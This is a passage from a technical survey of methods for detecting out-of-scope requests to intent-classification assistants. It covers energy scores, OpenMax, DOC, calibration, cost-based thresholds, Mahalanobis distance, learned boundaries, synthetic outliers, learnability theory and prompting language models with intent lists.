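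Energy helps only if the overall level of the scores is informative, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. The usual training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for an input doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the score of the correct class, which dominates the sum used to compute energy.

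*TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes receive systematically larger scores even when the evidence for them is no stronger. If payments were such a class, unsupported requests resembling payments would get misleadingly low energies. The paper proposes subtracting each class's average score, measured on in-distribution data, before calculating the energy.

Neither measure solves the problem of out-of-scope requests that resemble supported ones, since a question about a bill's due date can still closely match the intent for asking the amount.

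### A separate test for each intent

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) objected that a softmax threshold rejects inputs the classifier is unsure about, rather than inputs from unknown classes. Their method, OpenMax, also checks whether an input resembles training examples of the class it appears to belong to.

To prepare OpenMax, a developer runs the training examples through the classifier and records the list of class scores for each one. For each class, the developer averages the lists of the correctly classified examples and measures how far each example lies from that average. The developer then fits a statistical curve to the largest distances to estimate how likely a new input is to be an outlier. When a request arrives, OpenMax uses these estimates to reduce the scores of the leading classes and adds the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class. It then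 applies softmax to all the classes.

Suppose a message scores 4 for payment and 1 and 0 for the other two intents, but this pattern is unusual for a payment. If OpenMax moves three of the four payment points to "unknown", the known intents have scores of 1, 1 and 0, and "unknown" has 3. The probability of "unknown" is then about 0.76, so the detector rejects the message.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unknown categories and 15,000 artificial ones designed to fool a classifier. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than a softmax threshold, or about 4% of the test set. They acknowledged that OpenMax may fail to reject an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as an unknown type of shark when another type is known, so they also kept a threshold on uncertainty.

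DOC (deep open classification; Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) removes the competition between classes by replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, trained to distinguish that class from all the others. Each classifier converts its score z into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−z), and these probabilities need not add up to 1. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 would give 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would all give less than 0.01, so DOC would reject the message.

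DOC also sets a threshold for each class. It computes a standard deviation σ that measures how far the probabilities of the class's own training examples typically fall below 1. The threshold is 1 − 3σ or 0.5, whichever is higher. A class with a σ of 0.02 gets a threshold of 0.94, while one with a σ of 0.1 gets 0.7. Setting these thresholds requires no out-of-scope examples.

The table shows results for the 20 newsgroup subjects. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each known subject and for rejection.

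| Share of subjects known | OpenMax | DOC, all thresholds at 0.5 | DOC, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Fitted thresholds helped most when most of the test posts were on unknown subjects, and slightly lowered the score when most were on known ones. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) likewise reports that fitted thresholds improve rejection significantly but may reduce accuracy on known classes. OpenMax could probably have done better, since Shu and colleagues adapted it from images to text and left its settings at their defaults. The tests also used whole documents sorted by topic, which give a classifier much more information than a one-line request to a bank.

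DOC's yes-or-no classifiers are still trained only on known classes. The payment classifier learns to distinguish payment requests from requests about transaction history and account details, but it has no loan requests to learn from. DOC also cannot add new classes incrementally, which is inconvenient for an assistant like Erica that keeps gaining intents.

### What calibration changes

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Their paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. They found that the neural networks of the time were often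 overconfident, and that larger ones tended to be worse.

Their main remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number T before softmax. The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities fit held-out examples best. With a T of 2, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the highest probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74, but the predicted intent stays the same.

Temperature scaling can lower a request's confidence from above 0.8 to below it, which would turn an acceptance into a rejection at a fixed threshold of 0.8. If the operator lowers the threshold to match, most decisions will stay the same. With two intents, temperature scaling cannot change how requests rank by confidence, but with more intents it may reorder some of them. It mainly makes the confidence score easier to interpret and does little to separate supported from unsupported requests.

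Even that interpretation depends on the traffic. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, and *MetaMax* (2022) points out that conventional calibration methods assume every input belongs to a known class. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 94% of the in-scope messages to which it assigns a confidence of 0.94. If a fifth of all messages with that confidence are out of scope, it correctly handles only about 75% of the whole group. Calibration can also worsen when customers change how they write. Earlier work summarised in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate when the data shift.

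### Setting the threshold by cost

A rejection threshold should depend on how serious each kind of error is. Chow's reject rule (1970) applies this idea to classifiers that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a version with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, where c is less than 0.5. The classifier should reject a request if its best answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

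The same reasoning works for deciding whether a request is in scope. Let p be the probability that it is out of scope, C_r the cost of a false rejection and C_a the cost of a false acceptance, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the request has an expected cost of p × C_a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r. Rejection is cheaper when

p × C_a > (1 − p) × C_r, or equivalently p > C_r / (C_r + C_a).

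If accepting an out-of-scope request is five times as bad as rejecting a supported one, the assistant should reject any request whose probability of being out of scope is above 1/6, or about 0.17. It should therefore reject a request that has a 20% chance of being out of scope, even though the request is probably supported. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5.

A detector doesn't need to estimate p precisely for every request because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls on. But p is not the same as 1 minus the highest softmax probability. For the message with scores of 4, 4 and 0, that calculation would give about 0.5, even though the scores suggest only that the classifier can't choose between two supported intents.

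The value of p also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. Suppose a certain kind of message is twice as frequent among out-of-scope requests as among in-scope ones. In a service where 2% of all requests are out of scope, such a message has about a 4% chance of being one of them. In a service where 10% are out of scope, the chance is about 18%. If wrongly accepting a request is five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the assistant should accept the message in the first service and reject the same message in the second.

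This rule does not account for the risk that the router accepts a supported request but sends it to the wrong specialist. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) includes that risk and proves that the best detector uses a weighted sum of two quantities: the expected loss from misclassifying the input if it is in distribution, and how much more typical the input is of out-of-distribution data than of in-distribution data. If the misclassification risk is zero and correct rejections incur no loss, their rule reduces to the threshold above.

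Franc and colleagues used synthetic data to illustrate the benefit of combining the two scores. They required the detector to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of out-of-distribution inputs. The misclassification score alone could not meet these requirements. A detector using only the out-of-distribution score met them, with a classification error of 15.7% on the in-distribution inputs it accepted. Combining the two scores reduced this error to 13.3%. A developer could combine energy and softmax confidence similarly, although the proof assumes exact knowledge of both distributions, which no bank has.

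*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities contain significant errors. The earlier work proposed a different threshold for each class, as DOC later did.

### Limiting false rejections

Operators who have many supported requests on record but no reliable estimate of p can still choose a threshold that limits false rejections. Liu and colleagues did this informally by choosing an energy threshold that accepted a high fraction of in-distribution inputs, and split-conformal calibration adds a guarantee.

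The operator sets aside n in-scope requests not used in training and gives each an out-of-scope score, such as its energy. For a target false-rejection rate a, let k be a × n, rounded down. The threshold is the (k + 1)th-highest of these calibration scores, and the detector rejects any new request that scores above it. With 99 calibration requests and a target of 5%, a × n is 4.95, so k is 4 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score.

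If the new request is in scope and comes from the same source as the calibration requests, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The detector rejects the request only if its score is among the top k + 1, so the probability of a false rejection is at most (k + 1) / (n + 1), which is 5/100, or 5%, in the example. With 100 calibration requests and the sixth-highest score as the threshold, the limit is 6/101, or 5.9%, slightly above the target. Using the fifth-highest score would lower the limit to just under 5%.

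The limit is an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 99 calibration requests and no tied scores, the actual false-rejection rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 requests, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. The rate can also differ widely between intents. A detector could wrongly reject 3% of payment requests and 30% of requests for a rare service and still meet an overall target of 5%.

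This guarantee limits false rejections but not false acceptances, because the calculation uses no out-of-scope requests. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 5% of out-of-scope requests.

The limit on false rejections also holds only while in-scope traffic resembles the calibration data. If a bank calibrates on tidy sentences and its customers write "tsfr 200 to bank acc", false rejections may exceed the limit. The same can happen when the bank adds an intent, since the calibration set contains no requests for it. Regular recalibration on recent traffic would help, but someone must first remove the out-of-scope requests. If they remain, their high scores raise the threshold, and the detector accepts more requests like them.

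### Predicting which decisions are wrong

An operator with staff available could have them check the decisions most likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) adapts HolUE, a face recognition method, for this purpose. HolUE estimates how likely each of the detector's decisions is to be a false acceptance, a false rejection or a choice of the wrong class, without changing the decisions.

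HolUE represents a text as a direction in a high-dimensional space and estimates how precisely the text determines that direction. A garbled message should get a low precision estimate. HolUE also calculates the probability of each known class and of "unknown". A small neural network, trained on examples of the system's correct and incorrect decisions, combines the precision estimate and these probabilities into one uncertainty score.

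The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much F1 improves as the most uncertain cases are removed. A ratio of 1 means the uncertainty ranking is as good as possible, 0 means it is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse than random. On CLINC150, with the detector accepting 10% of out-of-scope queries, HolUE's ratio was 0.73, compared with 0.52 for a score based only on the precision of the text's representation and 0.15 for one based on distance from the acceptance threshold.

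Erlygin and Zaytsev did not compare HolUE with softmax confidence, but a later paper by Erlygin and colleagues did and found a small gap. At the same setting on CLINC150, temperature-calibrated softmax confidence scored 0.68, HolUE 0.69 and a new method, MPRisk, 0.71. Logistic regression scored 0.76 when trained on 14 measurements that included the softmax and MPRisk scores.

MPRisk estimates each type of error directly. For an accepted request, it uses the probabilities that the request is unknown and that it belongs to another known class. For a rejected one, it uses the probability that the request was supported, plus a penalty if the text's representation is imprecise. Performance depends heavily on how these components are weighted. With equal weights, MPRisk scored only 0.14 on CLINC150, so an operator would need labelled examples of the system's errors to tune the weights.

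Tuning can also leave MPRisk poor at detecting the errors an operator cares about most. On Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, almost all the errors were false rejections. With the tuned weights, MPRisk detected those well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for false acceptances was 0.20, far worse than chance. Erlygin and colleagues suggest instead tuning the weights to how serious the operator considers each type of error. This would suit a payment service that considers false acceptances five times as serious as false rejections.

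The results also differ between the two papers. HolUE's score on DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia articles, was 0.85 in the first and 0.52 in the second. MPRisk scored 0.72, which is clearly better than HolUE's second score but lower than its first.

Neither HolUE nor MPRisk gives error probabilities accurate enough for Chow's rule. On CLINC150, the expected calibration error was 0.240 for HolUE and 0.254 for a calibrated version of MPRisk, so predicted and actual error rates differed by about 25 percentage points on average. An operator could still use either method's rankings to decide which conversations staff should check first.

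## Learning the boundary of supported requests

A classifier can give a loan request a high payment score because it has learned only what separates payments from the other intents. Another approach is to measure a message's distance from the supported requests and reject the message if it is too far from all of them. This requires a measure of distance between sentences.

### Requests as points

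An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network called an encoder produces the list, which marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. The standard versions of the encoders BERT and RoBERTa produce 768 numbers per text. A good encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, so "send Mike RM10" should land near "transfer ten ringgit to Mike" and far from a request for a recipe.

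Training an encoder to classify a particular set of intents pulls the embeddings of each intent closer together. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on CLINC150 and measured the cosine similarity of the embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average similarity was 0.96 between a query and the centroid of its intent (the mean of the intent's embeddings), and about 0 between the centroids of different intents.

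The simplest detector rejects a request if its straight-line distance to the nearest centroid exceeds a threshold. This rule ignores the shape of the groups. Suppose payment requests typically vary by 0.5 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. A message 0.4 from the centroid in the first direction is ordinary, while one 0.3 away in the second direction is unusual, even though it is closer.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. In the example, it divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction, which gives 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64 for the first message and 0.09 / 0.01 = 9 for the second. The general formula for the score of an embedding x is

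d(x) = min over intents c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c),

where μ_c is the centroid of intent c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Podolskiy and colleagues estimated one matrix for all intents.

On CLINC150, Mahalanobis distance raised RoBERTa's AUROC to 0.984, from 0.971 with softmax confidence. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-scope queries, the share of out-of-scope queries accepted fell from 12.5% to 7.3%. But the method's performance depends on the encoder. With an older type of network on SNIPS, a dataset of seven intents, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.937 for softmax.

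The remaining errors included unsupported requests that resembled supported ones. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". Embeddings place texts about the same subject close together, which helps in recognising paraphrases but makes it harder to separate two similar tasks when only one is supported.

### When examples are few

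A new assistant may have only a few examples per intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault trained RoBERTa on five examples for each of the 12 intents in the ROSTD dataset (*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, 2023). Using Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-scope requests then gave an AUROC of only 0.850.

The problem was the covariance matrix, which has 768 rows and columns. Sixty examples can show variation in at most 59 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in every other direction. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula needs a makeshift substitute. To confirm this, Talur and colleagues kept the encoder trained on 60 examples but estimated the matrix from about 30,000. The AUROC rose to 0.989, so the embeddings were already good enough.

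A developer with 60 examples can't do this, but can use shrinkage instead. Talur and colleagues took 90% of the estimated matrix and added 10% of a matrix that assigns the same average variance to every direction. This raised the AUROC on ROSTD from 0.851 to 0.944 in their main comparison. Energy scored 0.939, and the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs. CLINC150 has 150 intents, so even five examples per intent give 750 in total. On that dataset, shrinkage added only half a point, and energy did as well as shrinkage.

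Talur and colleagues also found that out-of-scope queries get closer to supported ones as an assistant adds intents. Increasing the number of CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20 cut the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest centroid by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average distance between in-scope and out-of-scope queries was 37% shorter. An assistant like Erica, which roughly tripled its intents in seven years, would therefore accept more and more unsupported requests if its operator never changed the distance threshold.

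### Neighbours and local density

A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new message to the closest training requests rather than to a centroid. It can fit a group of any shape. But if it uses only one neighbour, a single mislabelled training request is enough to make it accept every message near it.

Local outlier factor (LOF) also accounts for how crowded the neighbourhood is. Suppose that payment requests lie about 0.1 apart and requests for a rarely used service about 0.5 apart. A message 0.4 from the nearest payment requests is roughly four times as isolated as they are, so LOF gives it a score of about 4 and would probably reject it. A message 0.4 from the nearest requests for the rarely used service scores about 0.8, which is normal, although a fixed distance threshold would treat the two messages alike.

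Developers can also train the encoder to make such comparisons easier. Contrastive training pulls requests with the same intent together and pushes those with different intents apart. One version uses triplets of a request, a second with the same intent and a third with a different intent. Training penalises the encoder unless the third request is further from the first than the second is, by at least a set margin. If the second is 0.6 away, the third is 0.8 away and the margin is 0.5, the penalty is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.3. KNNCL applies contrastive training to nearest neighbours and then detects outliers by density.

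The table compares these methods with adaptive decision boundaries (ADB), the learned boundaries that Zhang, Xu and Lin proposed in 2020. The scores are F1 on unknown requests with 25% of intents known, as listed in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024). The last row is calculated from the usual test sets.

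| Detector | CLINC150 | Banking77 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 92.0 | 72.6 | 7.1 |
| KNNCL | 93.6 | 79.3 | 15.3 |
| ADB | 92.4 | 85.1 | 91.0 |
| Rejecting everything | about 89 | about 86 | about 86 |

On StackOverflow, LOF and KNNCL rejected very few requests, and their scores imply that they caught only about 4% and 8% of the unknown ones. All three detectors used BERT, so they probably differed mainly in where they set the boundary between supported and unknown requests.

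Like ordinary training, contrastive training uses only known intents, so nothing in it pushes a loan request away from the payments group.

### One boundary per intent

ADB surrounds each intent's centroid with a ball and rejects any message outside all of the balls. Each ball is bounded, whereas the regions of a linear classifier extend indefinitely and can include messages unlike anything in the training data. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) explains that the size of the ball sets the trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances.

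Zhang, Xu and Lin first trained BERT to classify the known intents, then learned a radius around each intent's centroid. For each training request, the loss is the absolute difference between the radius and the request's distance from the centroid. Requests outside the radius therefore increase it during training, and requests inside reduce it.

Requests outside the boundary increase the radius and requests inside reduce it, all with equal weight, so the loss is smallest when the radius equals the median distance. If an intent had three training requests at distances of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6, the ideal radius would be 1.0, and the third request would lie outside its own intent's boundary. A detector that rejected half of all known requests could not have a known-intent F1 above 67, yet ADB scored between 86 and 89 with 75% of intents known. Either training stopped before the radii shrank that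 far, or the test requests lay closer to the centroids than the training requests did.

A later version, DA-ADB, also trains the encoder to take distance into account. The gains were small. With 75% of intents known, F1 on unknown requests rose from 84.9 to 86.0 on CLINC150 and from 67.3 to 69.4 on Banking77.

### Several clusters per intent

People can ask for the same thing in quite different ways. Some customers name the person they want to pay, while others give an account number. A single ball that covers both groups also covers the space between them, which may contain unsupported requests. Xu and colleagues therefore allow each intent several smaller regions.

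Their gate uses MiniLM, an encoder with 22 million parameters, without training it further. MiniLM turns each request into an embedding of 384 numbers, which the gate rescales to a length of 1. The k-means algorithm then divides each intent's training requests into two clusters by repeatedly assigning each request to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its requests.

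The gate measures distance from a centre with a simplified Mahalanobis formula that accounts for the variance in each dimension but ignores how the dimensions vary together. Each cluster's radius is

r = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its training requests' distances from the centre, and λ controls the width of the boundary. When a message arrives, the gate divides its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius and takes the smallest result. It accepts the message if this is at most 1.

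Suppose a cluster has a mean distance of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a λ of 0.5. Its radius is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1. A request at a distance of 1.05 has a ratio of 0.95 and passes. A request at 1.3 has a ratio of 1.18 and fails, unless another cluster accepts it. Raising λ to 2 increases the radius to 1.4, so both requests pass. The right λ depends on whether the assistant supports the request at 1.3, which cannot be determined from the training requests. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for the other datasets.

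The table gives the F1 on unknown requests, followed by the average F1 on known intents.

| Known-intent ratio | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.0 / 71.8 | 94.5 / 73.6 | 94.0 / 75.8 |
| 50% | 92.0 / 80.0 | 89.7 / 75.5 | 88.2 / 74.9 |
| 75% | 87.1 / 66.3 | 75.6 / 80.2 | 86.5 / 70.3 |

On unknown requests, the method beat the best earlier detector in the comparison by one or two points on CLINC150 and StackOverflow, and by 7 to 17 points on Banking77. The comparison did not include the detector from Zawbaa and colleagues, which has higher published scores.

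The boundaries account for only a small part of the lead on Banking77. When Xu and colleagues removed the gate and let the router reject requests instead, F1 at the 75% ratio fell only from 86.5 to 84.2, still about 15 points above DA-ADB. Removing the gate had a much larger effect on CLINC150, where the score fell from 87.1 to 66.5.

The choice of encoder also had a large effect. Replacing MiniLM in the gate with SmolLM, a language model six times its size, cut F1 on StackOverflow from 94.5 to 45.0 at the 25% ratio.

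The low known-intent scores seem to come mostly from the models after the gate, as Xu and colleagues suggest. At the 75% ratio on CLINC150, the whole system made about 1,360 errors if the test contained 30% of the 22,500 in-scope queries. An F1 of 87.1 allows only about 500 wrong decisions by the gate. The other 860 or so must have been supported requests that passed the gate and then received the wrong intent. If distances within a cluster roughly follow a normal distribution, about 31% of its requests lie beyond the radius of μ + 0.5σ. Rejecting all of them would have caused more than 500 errors, so other clusters must have accepted many of them.

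It is unclear whether the test included CLINC150's 1,200 purpose-written out-of-scope queries. Xu and colleagues list 22,500 samples, the exact number of in-scope queries, but they also say that the dataset has explicit out-of-scope samples and that they used some to choose λ. The scores are consistent with either possibility.

Whether the test set includes the purpose-written out-of-scope queries affects the comparison with earlier detectors. Zhang, Xu and Lin's test set had 5,700 queries, so it included all 1,200 of them. With 75% of intents known, about 41% of the test set is out of scope, compared with 25% without those queries. F1 tends to be lower when unknown requests are rarer, so leaving out the purpose-written queries would have put the new method at a disadvantage. It would also have removed the scattered, unexpected requests that most resemble real ones.

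### Training on examples of what to reject

The methods described so far learn only from supported requests. Training an extra "out of scope" class, like the one Larson and colleagues tested, also requires examples of unsupported requests. These take a lot of work to collect, so *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses two substitutes that are easier to obtain.

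One was sentences from public datasets, such as reading-comprehension questions and film reviews. The other was synthetic outliers, which they made by mixing the embeddings of two requests with different intents:

h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂,

where θ is a random number between 0 and 1. With a θ of 0.5, the mixture lies halfway between the two requests. It does not correspond to any actual sentence, but the classifier can still learn to reject that point. Each training batch had roughly one public sentence and four synthetic outliers for every real request.

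Synthetic outliers helped more than public sentences. On CLINC150 with 75% of intents known, F1 on unknown requests was 48.3 with public sentences alone, 80.4 with synthetic outliers alone and 86.3 with both. The source of the public sentences made little difference.

This is partly because every mixture lies on a straight line between two supported requests. Mixtures therefore fill the gaps between intents, where near out-of-scope requests are likely to fall. They don't cover the space beyond all the intents, so unrelated sentences are useful there.

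The space between two intents may also contain a third intent. If a synthetic outlier made by mixing a payment request with a balance question closely resembles requests to check whether a payment has gone through, the classifier learns to reject a supported task. Zhan and colleagues suspected a similar problem when accuracy on Banking77 dropped sharply after they increased the number of synthetic outliers from 400 to 5,000 per batch.

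#### DETER and DROID

Zawbaa and colleagues built on this method in a detector called DETER, which Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) extended in *DROID*. DROID combines two encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and TSDAE. The Universal Sentence Encoder is a general-purpose model that represents text as 512 numbers. TSDAE uses 768 and learns by reconstructing sentences from damaged copies, so developers can adapt it to a subject without labelling any text.

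Both of DROID's encoders stay fixed during training. Small networks reduce each embedding to 256 numbers, and a classifier assigns the combined 512 numbers to one of the known intents or to the extra out-of-scope class. DROID rejects a message if no known intent has a probability of at least 0.7. About 1.5 million parameters need training, compared with 125 million in Zhan and colleagues' system. Each pass through the training data includes 500 synthetic outliers and 500 public questions.

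The table again gives F1 on unknown requests, followed by F1 on known intents.

| Known-intent ratio | CLINC150 | StackOverflow | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6 / 94.0 | 97.2 / 87.7 | 96.6 / 85.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 / 93.8 | 94.0 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 87.9 |
| 75% | 92.5 / 93.2 | 90.1 / 87.8 | 91.2 / 89.1 |

These are the highest scores of any method in this section except DETER's, which were slightly better on unknown requests in StackOverflow and Banking77. But several features of the tests probably inflate the lead over other detectors.

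The researchers added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the test sets for all three datasets. For Banking77, most of these queries are unrelated to banking and easy to detect. The scores for the earlier detectors come from TEXTOIR, a toolkit for comparing such methods, and nearly all are identical to those in Xu and colleagues' paper, which does not mention adding these queries to Banking77. Suppose a detector has precision and recall of 67% on Banking77 with 75% of intents known, which gives it an F1 of 67, the same as ADB's. If it also catches 95% of the 1,200 added queries, its F1 rises to about 85 without any improvement in the detector. Most of DROID's 24-point lead over ADB in that test could therefore come from the added queries.

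On CLINC150, where adding these queries is normal practice, the lead over DA-ADB was between five and seven points. Even there, the detector may have had an advantage. Zawbaa and colleagues state that DETER's out-of-scope examples during training and validation included synthetic outliers and "unselected intents", which are the intents that the test treats as unknown. If DETER trained on them, it was recognising familiar intents rather than detecting new ones. Rashwan and colleagues describe DROID's training outliers as only synthetic and public, but their table of training data still lists the unselected intents.

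They also say they chose the threshold using only supported requests, but elsewhere they mention public sentences in the validation data. The second account is more plausible. Accuracy on supported requests is highest when a detector rejects nothing, so maximising it would not produce a threshold of 0.7.

Another test suggests that DETER's performance depended heavily on the text used to adapt TSDAE. On Banking77 with 25% of intents known, DETER had an F1 of 97.9 on unknown requests when its developers adapted TSDAE to CLINC150 text. It scored 89.8 without adaptation and 88.5 with text from a technical forum. Rejecting every request would have scored about 90. The 1,200 added queries also came from CLINC150, so adapting TSDAE to that dataset's style may have made them easier to recognise.

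### What supported examples cannot settle

Suppose two banks train their assistants on the same 1,000 payment requests, none of which mentions a future date. One bank supports scheduled payments and the other doesn't. Any training method that uses only these examples will produce the same detector for both banks, and it will be wrong about scheduled payments at one of them. More examples would help the first bank, but the second could never be sure that scheduled payments were missing from its data on purpose.

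Fang, Li and colleagues studied this kind of limit mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They assume that a training method receives n in-distribution examples and chooses a detector from a fixed set. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the method's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the set, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown inputs it might face.

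If those combinations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the rules never disagree about what to reject. This is because supported and unsupported requests can overlap. Suppose that 10% of supported requests and 10% of unsupported ones are just "cancel it". Whether to reject that request depends on how common unsupported requests are, and supported examples contain no information about that.

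Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and has no limit on how many different inputs its rules may accept. VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is. In ordinary classification, a finite value normally guarantees that enough examples will lead to a good rule. That guarantee fails here because the examples come from only one side of the boundary.

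Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable. One requires a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap between in-distribution and unknown inputs, and a set of rules that includes nearly every way of dividing those inputs. Messages of limited length form a finite but enormous set, so a method that had to see most supported messages would be useless to a bank. Another case has a bounded input space and a finite number of possible in-distribution sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each source, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible rates of both false rejections and false acceptances, whatever unknown inputs appear. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different methods.

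Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, given how well detectors often work. They also use a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case rather than setting one limit for all. Even then, a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, because unknown inputs can lie arbitrarily close to known ones, but further assumptions make it learnable.

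The most intuitive assumption is a gap between supported and unsupported requests. If every unsupported request is more than a known distance τ from every supported one, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example without ever making a false acceptance. False rejections become rarer as the examples cover more of the supported region. If that region also has a known maximum width, a single upper bound on the number of examples needed applies to all cases. Embeddings rescaled to a length of 1, like those in Xu and colleagues' gate, meet the width condition because no two can be more than 2 apart.

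The gap between supported and unsupported requests is harder to guarantee. An encoder may place a question about a bill's due date very close to one about its amount, and two employees with different permissions can send the same text. A detector may also need a very large number of examples. Halving a region along each dimension produces 4 cells in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten, and the detector may need examples in every occupied cell.

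Detection can also be learnable without a fixed gap if the density of either supported or unsupported requests changes smoothly, within known limits. If unsupported requests can't suddenly become common just outside the boundary, accepting a small area around each training example will admit few of them. This condition may not suit assistants, because unsupported requests may be most common right next to supported ones. For example, when Erica sends customers a summary of their subscriptions, some will ask it to cancel one.

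A third assumption is that the supported region is convex, meaning that every point between two supported requests is also supported. This assumption makes detection learnable under the weaker definition when combined with a lack of overlap and a condition that prevents requests from concentrating on the region's edge. Zhan and colleagues assumed the opposite when they labelled mixtures of supported requests as out of scope. Both assumptions add information that the examples lack, and at most one can be right about a given gap between intents.

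A developer can supply that missing information more directly by writing down what the assistant supports. One sentence stating that a bank does not schedule payments resolves the case of the two banks, which no number of ordinary payment requests could. A language model can read such a sentence, but a detector that only measures distances between embeddings cannot use it.

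## Asking a language model whether a request fits the list

A developer can describe an assistant's scope in a language model's prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Usually, the developer lists the supported intents, adds an option for requests that match none of them, and tells the model to reply with one label. This way, the developer doesn't have to train a classifier or choose a distance threshold.

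Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used a typical prompt in *Beyond the Known*. They described the task, listed the supported intents and told the model to reply with "Intent: XX" or "Intent: unknown". If the list contained only payments, transaction history and account details, the right reply to a loan request would be "Intent: unknown". A longer prompt can include a description or example requests for each intent.

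A model that replies in free text can also return a label that isn't on the list. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 all 150 of CLINC150's intents, about 8.5% of its replies named neither a listed intent nor "unknown". Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, prevented this by presenting each intent as a tool, adding one called "fallback", and forcing the model to call one of them, so the reply is always a valid option, though it may be the wrong one.

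Changing the scope only requires editing the list. To test this, *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, with 75 each. A RoBERTa classifier trained for the first app was 96.8% accurate on that app and 0% on the second, because it could output only the labels it had learned. Claude Haiku 4.5, given each app's list, was 94.3% accurate on the first and 93.9% on the second.

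### Early models and long lists

In the first results, with half of Banking77's intents hidden, GPT-3.5 caught 22% of the out-of-scope requests, while UniNL, a trained detector that compares requests with their nearest neighbours, caught 78%. Wang and colleagues then varied the number of supported intents and kept 20 unsupported ones. The table shows out-of-scope recall.

| Supported intents | GPT-3.5, names only | GPT-3.5, five examples per intent | UniNL |
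|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.6% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.7% | 79.5% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 87.9% |
| 30 | 30.6% | 47.6% | 78.1% |
| 40 | 31.9% | 32.8% | 77.3% |

GPT-3.5 nearly matched the trained detector when given five intents and five examples of each, but with 40 intents it missed two-thirds of the unsupported requests. A longer list has more labels that almost fit, and the model tended to pick one of them.

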